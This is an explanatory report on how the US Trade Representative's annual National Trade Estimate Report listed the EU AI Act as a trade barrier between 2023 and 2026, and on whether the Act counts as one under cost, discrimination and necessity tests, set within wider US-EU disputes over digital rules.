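# The 2025 US Trade Barriers Report and the EU AI Act

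## What is the National Trade Estimate Report, and how did it treat the AI Act before 2025?

The National Trade Estimate (NTE) Report is the US government's yearly list of foreign laws, rules and practices that hold back American exports, investment and electronic commerce. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), the part of the President's executive office that negotiates and enforces trade policy, compiles it for the President and Congress. Most of its several hundred pages deal with long-running disputes over things like meat inspection, wine labels and screen quotas for French films. On 31 March 2025, ten weeks after President Trump returned to office, the USTR published an edition that also listed several digital laws of the European Union, including the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The USTR had already objected to the Act under President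 Biden, in 2023 and, more narrowly, in 2024.

### Who writes the report, and from what

Congress required the report in Section 181 of the Trade Act of 1974 (19 U.S.C. § 2241). The USTR must send its analysis of the previous calendar year to the President, the Senate Finance Committee and the relevant House committees by 31 March each year.

The foreword to USTR's *2024 National Trade Estimate Report on Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024) lists the report's sources as the office's own staff, other departments (chiefly Commerce and Agriculture), US embassies, official trade advisory committees, and replies to a public notice. Companies can contribute by replying to the notice. For the 2025 edition, USTR published its *Request for Comments on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024) on 3 September 2024, almost seven months before the report. Anyone may reply, and consumer groups do, but trade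 associations submit long lists they have already compiled. CCIA (2023), the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, counted 40 digital trade barriers in the EU as of October 2022, including the draft AI Act. About half of the 40 were still in development. USTR tends to attribute complaints to unnamed "stakeholders", so outsiders can't trace an entry to a particular filing, but the Act was on the industry's list five months before the 2023 edition appeared.

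The USTR's 2024 National Trade Estimate Report sorts trade barriers into 14 categories and includes significant ones whether or not they break international trade rules. It gives the example of a very high tariff, which is lawful unless the country has promised to stay below a certain rate. The report can list such a tariff even when it is lawful, so a listing is not an allegation that the foreign law is illegal.

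In practice, an entry on a technology law consists of a description and a complaint, often no more than a paragraph or two long, and does not measure the damage. Section 181 calls for estimates of the damage where possible, but the office concedes that it has no readily available figure for the cost added by non-tariff barriers (laws, rules or practices other than import duties that hinder trade).

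### What follows from a listing

Being listed in the report puts a country on notice but does not necessarily lead to enforcement, according to Nasr (2024) in *Why a USTR Report Represents Another Step Back for Digital Trade*, an article for a CCIA project. *U.S. Calls Out Foreign Trade Barriers* (2021), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes how administrations have used the report, first to collect the barriers and then to attack particular ones. In a separate paper on enforcement priorities, USTR officials called the 2021 edition an inventory of the barriers they and other agencies were working on.

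Under *19 U.S.C. § 2241*, the USTR must tell Congress what it has done about the barriers it identifies, or why it has done nothing. The statute names negotiations and Section 301 as two kinds of action. This requirement puts some pressure on the USTR, because a senator can ask every spring what has been done about a foreign law on the list.

Under Section 301 of the same Trade Act, a complaint can lead to a tariff. The USTR can open a case on its own initiative, or a company or other interested party can petition for one. The USTR has 45 days to decide whether to accept a petition. A case doesn't require an NTE entry, though an entry is an obvious starting point. The USTR announces the investigation, asks the foreign government for consultations, and takes written comments and usually testimony. It must then reach a finding, normally within 12 months if no trade agreement is at issue.

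The USTR must find both that the foreign practice is unjustifiable, unreasonable or discriminatory and that it burdens or restricts US commerce. An "unjustifiable" practice violates America's international legal rights, and the USTR must act against it, with some exceptions. "Unreasonable" is a much looser standard, because a practice can be unfair under the statute without breaching any agreement. The USTR may choose whether to act against unreasonable or discriminatory practices. If it does, it proposes a remedy and takes comments again. It can then impose duties on goods or fees and restrictions on services, or accept a deal in which the other government drops or changes the practice. The duties need not fall on the industry in dispute.

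France went through the whole sequence over its digital services tax, a levy on the revenue of large internet companies. The USTR opened an investigation in July 2019, found in December that the tax discriminated against American firms, and in July 2020 announced duties of 25 percent on French goods such as handbags and cosmetics, but never collected them. In October 2021 the United States settled with France and four other European countries. According to the 2024 edition, the five agreed to credit some of the tax against a planned international tax, and the United States ended its Section 301 actions.

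### The European laws in question

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. It bans a few practices outright, such as social scoring. AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and medical devices count as high-risk, and their providers must manage risks, document the system, allow for human oversight and verify that the system complies before they sell it. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure rules, while most other AI software faces almost no obligations under the Act. Separate rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and include large language models. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report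 serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it took more than 10^25 computing operations to train.

The AI Act affects trade because it covers foreign companies. It applies to any provider that puts a system or model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and to foreign firms whose systems produce output for use in the EU. Fines run up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for banned practices, and up to €15 million or 3 percent for most other breaches. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from 2 February 2025, the duties on general-purpose models from 2 August 2025, most of the rest from 2 August 2026, and the rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products from 2 August 2027. The EU has since postponed the high-risk dates. Little beyond the bans applied when the USTR published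 its 2025 edition.

American complaints about the AI Act usually accompany complaints about two platform laws, neither of which regulates AI specifically. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes competition duties on very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. For example, it forbids them from ranking their own services above those of rivals. By early 2024, as Nasr points out, the European Commission (the EU's executive) had designated six gatekeepers, five American and one Chinese. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle illegal content and requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce wider risks, such as those to elections or minors.

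### The AI Act in the earlier editions

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, three weeks after the USTR published that year's edition. The next edition, released on 31 March 2022 (USTR, 2022), was the first that could have included an entry on the proposal, but there is firm evidence of coverage only from 2023.

USTR (2023) mentioned the draft Act twice in the edition released on 31 March 2023, under Biden's trade representative, Katherine Tai. In the section on digital trade, the office warned that the Act's requirements "may impact AI exports". This complaint was broad and tentative, as might be expected while the European Parliament and the member states were still rewriting the text. In the section on intellectual property, the office made a more specific objection to the disclosure of source code.

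A year later, only the specific objection remained. In the edition of 29 March 2024, USTR staff wrote that drafts of the Act did not adequately protect proprietary information in source code that companies would have to disclose to authorities. The reference to drafts was slightly out of date, since the European Parliament had approved the final text on 13 March, but the report formally covers the previous calendar year. The digital trade section of the EU chapter now dealt only with digital services taxes and network usage fees, payments that European telecoms operators wanted from large internet companies.

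The 2024 report cut material on many subjects, and the AI Act was a small part of it. By Nasr's count, the report went from 466 pages to 392. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Trade Barrier Report Shrinks as Businesses Fret* (2024), another law firm's note, gives the number of markets covered as 59, down from 64. The deepest cuts were to the coverage of data localization rules, which make companies store data inside the country. Denamiel, Strezewski and Reinsch (2024), of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cite a tally by the newsletter *Inside U.S. Trade* that found a subheading on these rules in seventeen country chapters in 2023 and three in 2024. The report no longer mentioned the DMA, and its only remaining concerns about the DSA were over copyright and trademarks.

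Tai defended the cuts on principle. In the statement accompanying the release (USTR, 2024), she said the office was returning the report to its "stated statutory purpose" and that every government has a sovereign right to regulate for legitimate public policy reasons. In her view, earlier editions had included measures regardless of whether they were valid exercises of that right. Her examples were easy cases, and none was a technology law: South African efforts to make the economy more equitable after apartheid, import licences for narcotics and explosives, and limits on imports of endangered species.

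The USTR also changed its definition of a barrier. According to Denamiel and colleagues, it defined barriers in 2023 as government policies that restrict trade, and singled out data localization as a concern. In the 2024 foreword, it defined them as measures that "unduly impede" trade and no longer mentioned localization. The USTR still acknowledged that a government might invoke a public purpose as a pretext, in which case the facts would matter, but the critics mostly overlooked this safeguard.

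Business groups were angry. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Decries USTR’s Capitulation on Foreign Trade Barriers* (2024), published the same day, the Chamber's head of international affairs, John Murphy, accused the office of choosing to "ignore or excuse" barriers against American companies. Eleven days later, Murphy (2024) directly criticized the sovereign-right argument. Nasr gives the fullest version of the objection. Nearly every government calls its rules legitimate, including governments that write them to favour local firms, so almost any rule would pass a test of legitimate purpose. Other countries may also take a deletion as permission to copy the rule. Section 181 contains no exception for laws that a foreign government defends as in the public interest.

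Consumer groups disagreed. Public Citizen's *Annual USTR Report Another Step Toward Biden’s Worker-Centered Trade Approach* welcomed an edition that was no longer "simply a hit list" of laws that large corporations dislike. In *Examining the USTR’s new approach to identifying trade barriers*, also for Public Citizen, Bailey and Camarillo (2024) wrote that administrations of both parties had long used the report to repeat corporate demands. Twenty-four organizations signed a letter praising Tai. That autumn, Public Citizen's *Comment to USTR on Significant Foreign Trade Barriers*, filed for the 2025 edition, called the report "a value judgment" about what US policy priorities are.

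On the wording of the statute I think the critics have the better case...

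## What did the 2025 report say about the AI Act, and is the Act a trade barrier?

USTR (2025) released the 2025 edition on Monday 31 March, two days before President Trump announced his "reciprocal" tariffs, import duties meant to match other countries' tariffs and offset their non-tariff barriers. The report was 397 pages long, five more than the year before. According to Lawder's Reuters dispatch, *USTR releases trade barriers report ahead of Trump’s reciprocal tariffs*, it was still unclear that day how the report would affect the tariffs. St. Louis (2026) recalls in *Trump’s Updated “Special Book”* that Trump waved the report about at the tariff announcement and called it a "special book".

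The AI Act was a minor item in the report. Lawder's summary of the EU material covers digital services taxes, the carbon border levy, slow approvals of genetically modified crops and a rule on recycled plastic in packaging, but does not mention AI.

### The AI Act entry

According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2025), a column for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the USTR gave the EU's digital rules "a few pages" in the report's EU chapter. These pages cover the DSA, the DMA, the Data Act (which governs access to data from connected devices) and the AI Act, in that order. They then discuss the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, under the heading "Data Localization", and close with the framework that lets companies send personal data from the EU to the United States. Since six subjects share a few pages, the AI Act probably got less than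 a page.

The USTR's objections to the Act are harder to establish. *Trump’s USTR Puts America First* (2025), a comment by NetChoice, a trade association of online companies, describes the entry as introducing the Act as "a new compliance burden". *Comments to USTR on the National Trade Estimate Report* (2025), filed that autumn by the consumer group Public Citizen, cites "unclear," "potentially restrictive" and "burdensome" as the USTR's labels for digital policies around the world, but doesn't tie any of them to the AI Act. Neither source quotes the AI Act passage, so its wording can't be confirmed from them.

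Neither source reports that the USTR accused the Act of discrimination, either. NetChoice's omission is some evidence that the USTR did not, because the group was keen to show that Europe singles out American companies. NetChoice does report that the USTR's DMA entry highlighted the targeting of US gatekeepers, but on the DSA it mentions only stepped-up enforcement. The USTR probably complained of unequal treatment under the DMA and of burden under the AI Act, though this is an inference from a lobby group's summary.

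NetChoice is less reliable on the 2024 edition. It presents the AI Act as an addition in 2025, although that earlier edition kept a narrow complaint about it, as Nasr noted at the time. NetChoice also says the 2024 edition covered the GDPR, while Public Citizen counts the GDPR among the laws the USTR left out that year. In 2025, the USTR moved the AI Act from a minor part of the discussion of trade secrets back alongside the EU's other big digital laws.

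The USTR also defined trade barriers broadly. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *USTR Enumerates Foreign Trade Barriers Ahead of Tariff Announcement*, the definition covered laws, regulations, policies and practices, including "non-market" ones.

### American reactions

NetChoice called the report a "much-needed shift". It wrote that the AI Act's rules "disproportionately hit" the American firms leading AI development, but gave no figures to support this.

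CCIA (2025) also welcomed the report, but for other reasons. It praised the report's "reinstatement" of several digital barriers, listing data localization, asymmetric platform regulations, link taxes and discriminatory taxes or rules aimed at US companies. "Asymmetric" is the association's usual word for laws like the DMA, which bind only the largest platforms. The statement does not name the AI Act. CCIA valued the report for what it might lead to, calling it a "blueprint" for enforcement and future trade negotiations. Writing for The App Association, which represents app developers, Reed (2025) similarly described the report in *Statement from ACT* as "a roadmap for enforcement priorities" and stressed the obstacles facing small businesses.

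Public Citizen objected the next day in *2025 Annual USTR Report Resurrects Corporate Wishlist* (2025). Its co-president, Robert Weissman, warned of "open season on democratic policymaking", and the group named laws on emerging technologies such as AI among the report's targets. In its autumn filing, it specifically asked the USTR to take the AI Act off the list. It argued that US attacks on foreign technology rules make similar rules harder to pass at home and push other countries to look for non-American suppliers.

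The same filing asks the USTR to confine itself to "actual trade policies" such as tariffs and quotas, but also to list more foreign failures on labour and the environment. Its example is a Kenyan law that, by its account, shields US technology companies from Kenyan courts. That law, like the AI Act, is neither a tariff nor a quota, so both sides want the report to cover domestic regulations they dislike.

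Whether the AI Act is a trade barrier depends on what the term means. In this debate it has at least three meanings: a rule that raises exporters' costs, a rule that treats foreign companies worse than domestic ones, and a rule that is stricter than its purpose requires.

### What the Act costs exporters

The Act is plainly a trade barrier in the sense that American exporters must spend money to meet its requirements for high-risk systems. Nearly all product rules, including American ones, are barriers in this sense, so the useful question is how much compliance costs.

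In comments to the USTR, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group generally sceptical of regulation, names six EU measures: the DMA, the GDPR, the AI Act, the rules on screening foreign investment, and drafts on cybersecurity certification and space activities. According to the summary, each directly costs, or is likely to cost, major US technology firms more than $100 million a year, with much larger indirect costs from delayed launches and lost innovation. The comments apparently came after the 2025 report, since the Commission proposed its space law only in June 2025, so the USTR can't have based its entry on this figure.

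There are good reasons not to rely on ICLE's $100 million figure. ICLE gives the same minimum cost, at least $100 million, for a privacy law in force since 2018 and a space law that nobody yet has to obey, which suggests a round threshold rather than six separate measurements. The wording also doesn't make clear whether $100 million is the cost to each firm or to all of them together. Even $100 million per firm would be small for the companies concerned. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and $100 million is 0.03 percent of that.

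The Commission's own estimate was far lower, though the Commission had reasons to want a low one. When it proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of roughly 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. At the top of that range, a company would have to bring some 6,000 high-risk systems to market every year to spend $100 million. But the estimate predates the rules on general-purpose models and leaves out the quality-management system required of providers. A study for the Commission put the cost of setting one up from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000. A large medical-device maker already has such a system, but a ten-person start-up would usually have to build one.

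The US Chamber of Commerce represents another group that bears costs under the Act. Sean Heather, its senior vice president for international regulatory affairs, testified at a House hearing on the AI Act on 21 May 2025 and said the Chamber's members range from small businesses and local chambers to global corporations. Most such companies buy AI rather than build it. The Act gives business users of high-risk systems lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning a person to oversee the system and keeping its logs. An estimate limited to big technology firms leaves out the cost of these duties.

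A cost estimate would be useful in a trade dispute only if it subtracted what companies would spend on testing and documentation anyway, and what they save by following one European law instead of up to 27 national ones. It would also need to compare American firms with European ones. Fixed compliance costs burden small companies most, and a small AI developer in Lyon has fewer sales to spread them over than Google does. High costs alone therefore don't show that the Act favours European firms.

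### Whom each law catches

The charge of discrimination is stronger against the DMA. It presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it runs a platform with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, and either has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years or has a market value of at least €75 billion. American companies owned 21 of the 22 services covered by the first designations in 2023, according to CCIA's *2025 Digital Trade Barriers in the EU* (2025). The Commission has since designated Booking as a gatekeeper, which is based in Amsterdam but has an American parent.

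Murphy, of the US Chamber, argues that "formally identical" treatment is no defence, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules also forbid discrimination in effect. The WTO's services agreement does treat identical rules as less favourable to foreigners if they tilt competition towards domestic suppliers, but only in sectors that a member has agreed to open. A complainant must also show that comparable European companies get an advantage, and a list of mostly foreign companies is not enough to prove that. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, similarly argues that regulation is legitimate when it is neutral, evidence-based and proportionate, and becomes a trade problem when it works as "a discriminatory tool". Like Murphy, it uses the DMA as its example.

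Most of the AI Act works differently, because the duties depend on what a system does. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk regardless of the seller's location or size. Some rules do treat foreign companies differently. Providers of high-risk systems from outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, and so must most foreign providers of general-purpose models. Small companies with an office in the EU get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test systems under a regulator's supervision. These differences cost a company like Microsoft little, because it already has European subsidiaries.

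The rules for the largest models come closer to the DMA, because they turn on a size threshold, the 10^25 training operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, nearly four times the threshold. The French company Mistral released Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the same week. A model of that size would reach the threshold at about 13.6 trillion tokens, fewer than Meta used. A European company of modest size could therefore reach the threshold and owe the same duties as Meta. Under the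 DMA, a European platform company could not become a gatekeeper just by running a large computation.

American companies still train most of the models above the threshold of 10^25 operations, and an opponent of the Act might cite a WTO case to argue that it therefore discriminates against them. In 2012 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, ruled against a US ban on flavoured cigarettes that exempted menthol. The banned clove cigarettes came mostly from Indonesia and the menthol ones mostly from American factories, yet both flavours made it easier for young people to start smoking. By analogy, a critic would have to show that the models just below the threshold are mostly European and just as dangerous as the ones above it.

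The second half of that argument has some basis, since computing power is a rough proxy for capability and newer training methods let smaller models match older and larger ones. But the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risks, and a provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose them. The threshold is also a fixed number, so it should catch more companies from more countries as computing gets cheaper. If the Commission raised it to spare smaller developers, the total burden would fall, but the companies still covered would probably be more American than before, which would make the complaint of unequal effect look stronger.

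NetChoice's word "disproportionately" is therefore a fair description of who trains the largest models, but it is weak evidence of discrimination and doesn't apply to the high-risk rules.

### The source-code complaint

By 2025 the final text was in force, so anyone could check the USTR's earlier complaint about source code against it.

The Commission's 2021 draft let national authorities see the source code of a high-risk system on a reasoned request if they needed it to assess compliance. Article 74 of the final Act also requires the authority to have first exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents, or found them insufficient. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, "including source code". Authorities may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must secure it against intrusion, and must delete it when they no longer need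 it.

Article 92, which covers general-purpose models, is looser and does not make source code a last resort. The Commission can request access to a model through its programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code", when the documents it has are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risks. It must state its reasons, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The same confidentiality duties apply.

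These terms look much like ones the United States has accepted. The trade agreement it signed with Mexico and Canada in Trump's first term bars governments from demanding source code as a condition of import or sale, but lets regulators obtain it for a specific investigation or inspection, subject to safeguards against disclosure. The American position has also been inconsistent since then. Nasr notes that the USTR withdrew its support for proposed WTO rules protecting source code in October 2023, and did the same in talks with Indo-Pacific countries a month later. A few months after that, it published its complaint about source code in the AI Act.

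The objection about source code from 2023 and 2024 was largely out of date by 2025 as a criticism of the Act's text. A practical worry remains, because authorities in 27 countries may hold sensitive material and a confidentiality article doesn't prevent leaks. For developers of large models, the trained parameters and training methods are probably more valuable secrets than source code, and the Act requires developers to document their training methods for the Commission. A complaint about that documentation would be more relevant.

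### Is the Act stricter than it needs to be?

A rule can break WTO law even if it treats everyone alike. For goods, such as medical devices that contain AI, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade forbids technical regulations that restrict trade more than a legitimate objective requires. For services, which probably include most AI used over the internet, necessity usually comes up only after a government has breached a commitment, when it can defend its law as necessary to protect, for example, public order, health or privacy.

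Tribunals weigh how important the objective is, how much the law contributes to it and how far it restricts trade. They then compare the law with alternatives proposed by the complaining country, which must be less restrictive, reasonably available and able to give the same protection. The complaining country can't just argue that the other side wants too much protection. The United States benefited from this approach in 2005, when Antigua challenged its laws against online betting and the Appellate Body accepted that they were necessary to protect public morals. The US defence still failed in part, because the government could not show that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking bets on horse races.

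The EU can reasonably argue that the AI Act serves a legitimate public purpose. Its stated aims include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and some of the harms it targets have already occurred. The Dutch tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families in a campaign against childcare-benefit fraud that used a risk-scoring model, which considered whether a parent was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The Act classifies systems that decide on public benefits as high-risk and requires data checks, records and human oversight for them. Public Citizen makes a similar argument more generally, describing many so-called digital barriers as privacy, anti-discrimination and anti-monopoly safeguards.

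The Act could have a good purpose and still impose unnecessary duties. One alternative is to rely on existing discrimination and product-liability law and act after harm occurs. The EU would answer that rejected job applicants seldom learn how a model scored them, so lawsuits come late or never. For the largest models, the alternative is voluntary testing, which gives the same protection only if companies keep testing when it becomes expensive.

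The American critics have not made this case against the AI Act in any detail. NetChoice attacked the Act by name but proposed no alternative. ICLE's comments allege a breach of WTO rules, but the allegation concerns the draft cybersecurity scheme. A serious complaint would probably have to address the Act's duties one by one. It could challenge, for example, a duty in the high-risk rules as adopted in 2024. If a provider concludes that its recruitment tool is exempt from the main requirements because it does only a narrow clerical task, the provider must still document that conclusion and register the tool in an EU database.

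## How does the listing fit the wider US pressure on European technology rules?

The Trump administration began attacking European technology rules seven weeks before the 2025 report came out and was still doing so in late 2026. Most of the pressure concerned the DMA, the DSA and digital services taxes. Of the twelve measures and demands in the table, only three targeted the AI Act or the rules made under it.

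| Date | American measure or demand | European rules at issue | AI Act? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | DSA, GDPR, AI regulation in general | Not by name |
| February 2025 | Memorandum on foreign fines and taxes | Digital services taxes, DMA, DSA | No |
| March 2025 | NTE Report | DMA, DSA, Data Act, GDPR, AI Act | Yes |
| April 2025 | "Reciprocal" tariffs | None in particular | No |
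| April 2025 | Objections to the EU's AI code of practice | Rules for general-purpose AI models | Yes |
| August 2025 | Joint Statement | Network usage fees, "unjustified digital trade barriers" | Not by name |
| December 2025 | USTR threat against European service firms | Taxes, fines and lawsuits | No |
| March 2026 | NTE Report | Digital laws in general, including the AI Act | Yes |
| June 2026 | Threat of a 100 percent tariff | Digital services taxes | No |
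| July 2026 | Letter from House members | DMA, DSA | No |
| July 2026 | Announcement of a Section 301 case | Fines on US technology firms | No |
| October 2026 | Warning over steel tariffs | DMA | No |

### February to April 2025

Vice President JD Vance warned on 11 February 2025 that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He was speaking at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a meeting of governments and AI companies. The timing suggested that he meant the AI Act, whose first bans had begun to apply nine days earlier, but the European laws he criticized by name were the DSA, for its rules on online content, and the GDPR, for its cost to small firms.

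Ten days later, Trump signed a memorandum on "overseas extortion" and unfair fines, directing the USTR to consider reopening the Section 301 cases on digital services taxes from his first term, which covered France, Austria, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The White House said in an accompanying fact sheet that the DMA and DSA would also face scrutiny. Neither document mentions the AI Act.

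In March, technology lobbyists sent the USTR comments for a separate report Trump had ordered on unfair trade practices. In theory, that report informed the tariff rates he announced on 2 April, but the USTR never published it, according to Public Citizen's *Method to the Madness*.

In practice, the rates came from a formula. The administration took the US goods deficit with each trading partner, divided it by US goods imports from that partner, and halved the result. In 2024 the deficit with the EU was about $236 billion and imports were about $606 billion:

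tariff ≈ ½ × (236 ÷ 606) ≈ 19.5 percent

The administration rounded this up to 20 percent, then cut the rate to 10 percent a week later while it negotiated. The formula leaves out services, which include most AI sold over the internet, and has no term for foreign laws. Trump's tariff order did cite the 2025 NTE Report as evidence of non-tariff barriers. The report therefore helped justify the tariffs but did not determine their size, and repealing the AI Act would not have lowered the EU's rate.

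The most direct American move against the AI Act came later that month, when, according to press reports, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The code describes in detail how providers can meet their duties on documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. Signing it is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Commission didn't publish the final code until July, so an objection in April could still affect the text, whereas changing the Act itself would have taken new legislation.

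### The Joint Statement

By July, the dispute over digital rules had become part of a larger trade negotiation. According to the law firm Covington (2026), a 30 percent American tariff on EU goods was due to take effect on 1 August, and European countermeasures on up to €93 billion of American exports were due on 7 August. Trump and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, agreed on 27 July to cap the tariff on most EU goods at 15 percent. The two sides expected to publish a joint text within days but did not do so until 21 August.

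Digital rules were one reason for the delay. The *Financial Times* reported on 17 August that negotiators disagreed over the wording on non-tariff barriers, a term the Americans took to include the EU's digital laws. The newspaper said that the US wanted to keep concessions on the DSA possible and that the Commission refused.

In the final text of the Joint Statement, the two sides "commit to address unjustified digital trade barriers". The statement doesn't define "unjustified", list the barriers or set a deadline. It then makes two specific commitments: the EU will not adopt or maintain network usage fees, and neither side will charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The first required little change from the EU, which had no such fees in force.

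The section on environmental and corporate rules is more specific, naming the EU's deforestation regulation, its carbon border levy and two laws on corporate sustainability. It also records what the EU will do about American concerns over them. The negotiators were evidently willing to name laws when they could agree on what to promise, but they named no digital law. AI appears in the text in connection with purchases, where the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion worth of American AI chips.

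As Covington notes, the deal has no binding legal text, which leaves room for conflicting readings. The United States can argue that the deal covers the AI Act, because the USTR had listed it as a trade barrier less than five months earlier. The EU can reply that it promised to address only unjustified barriers and considers its own laws justified. South Korea made a firmer promise in its own deal with Washington, which ITIF (2026) cites as committing it not to discriminate against American companies in digital services policy.

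### Threats after the deal

On 25 August, four days after the Joint Statement, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes, "Digital Services Legislation" or "Digital Markets Regulations". He said these were "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology" and that they spared China's largest technology companies. Judging by the names, he almost certainly meant the DSA and the DMA. He did not mention AI rules.

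On 5 September, Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation after the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion over its advertising business (The Washington Times, 2025). The Commission imposed the fine under the EU's ordinary competition law, which is decades older than the DMA. Trump objected to European penalties on American companies, whatever the legal basis.

In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers in Brussels that lower steel and aluminium tariffs would depend on a more "balanced" approach to digital rules. The USTR went further in a post on X on 16 December, accusing the EU and some member states of "discriminatory and harassing" lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives against American service providers, and threatening fees or restrictions on European ones. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* lists DHL, SAP, Amadeus,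 Capgemini, Publicis and Mistral AI among the companies the USTR named, and cites an unnamed source who said a Section 301 investigation was being prepared. Transport Topics, a trade newspaper, reports that the post also named Accenture, Siemens and Spotify.

Mistral is the only company on these lists whose main business is building AI models. The USTR presented it as a European firm that has free access to the American market and could lose it. Mistral is therefore a possible target of retaliation, but that doesn't mean the retaliation would be over the AI Act.

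A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner for the internal market, whom Bloomberg's *US, EU Feuds on Digital Rules Set to Erupt in 2026* (2025) describes as an architect of the DSA. Breton had also been one of the AI Act's main advocates inside the Commission, but the US objections to him concerned online speech.

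### The 2026 edition of the report

The USTR listed the AI Act again in the edition of 31 March 2026. St. Louis describes the Act's listing as similar to the previous year's and says the report now also covers AI policies in five other jurisdictions, including Japan's subsidies for domestic AI infrastructure and procurement rules in South Korea and Ecuador. Most of these additions concern attempts to build up local AI industries. Complaints about such policies are more conventional than the one about the AI Act, because a subsidy or a buy-local rule explicitly favours domestic companies and most of the Act's duties do not.

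The 2026 report was more than 130 pages longer than the 2025 edition, according to Spiegelman (2026) of the newsletter *Inside U.S. Trade*, and had new passages on the promises that countries had made in their trade deals with Trump. By St. Louis's count, it criticized laws on cross-border data flows in 34 jurisdictions, up from 27, and digital competition laws or proposals in nine. Public Citizen's *Map*, published that June, found complaints about digital policies in 76 countries, up from 65 the year before. The entry on the AI Act did not change, so it made up a smaller share of the report.

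The USTR's press release quoted Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, on tariffs and the new trade deals but did not mention technology rules (USTR, 2026), which suggests that the agency had different priorities.

Industry groups were divided on how much AI rules mattered. CCIA (2026) had given the USTR a list of 516 enacted or proposed digital barriers in 61 countries. When it welcomed the report, it singled out digital services taxes, platform regulation, data localization, limits on cloud services, local content quotas and payments to news publishers, but not AI regulation. The Consumer Technology Association, whose members include many electronics makers, filed more broadly on 30 October 2025 for the same edition, asking the USTR to consider measures on "critical and emerging technologies" as well as digital regulation in general. CCIA's platform companies have more to lose from the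 DMA than from the AI Act, which may explain the difference.

### The Section 301 announcement of July 2026

Section 301 mattered more in 2026 than in 2025 because it offered a lasting replacement for Trump's largest tariffs. He had imposed those tariffs under emergency powers, and the Supreme Court had struck them down. The temporary 10 percent tariff that replaced them was due to expire in July.

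At first the administration seemed to prefer talks about the DMA. Greer said in April that his government was discussing the law with the Commission "really for the first time ever". In June, ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) quoted him and described what an investigation of the DMA could look like if the talks failed. That month, in a separate dispute, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital taxes, as Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* reported.

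In a letter reported on 21 July, members of Congress asked Trump for a Section 301 investigation. They said the DMA and the DSA fell disproportionately on companies such as Apple, Google, Meta and Amazon, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). ITIF (2026) reported 25 signatories, all from the House.

Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA. It found that Google favoured its own services in search results and kept app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. Greer complained the same day that the EU's fines on Google alone came to more than 2 percent of the EU budget, a larger contribution than many member states make, according to Feng (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. He also said the fine created uncertainty for the trade deal, according to Euronews' *Google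 fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

Trump announced the investigation on 24 July in a social media post. He accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, Associated Press). Section 301 gives him no power to reverse the penalties. The United States can impose tariffs until the EU gives way, but only the Commission or the EU's courts can cancel a Commission fine.

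The USTR probably never formally opened the case. To start a Section 301 investigation, it has to publish a notice defining the practice at issue, and a presidential post is not enough. Superville and Binkley wrote that the United States "will open" an investigation, and neither they nor Feng mention a notice. ITIF did describe the administration as "initiating" a case, but it was reacting to Trump's announcement. Later reports of American pressure on the EU concern other measures. The case was most likely still only an announcement in early December, though the evidence for this is mostly the absence of reports that it had opened.

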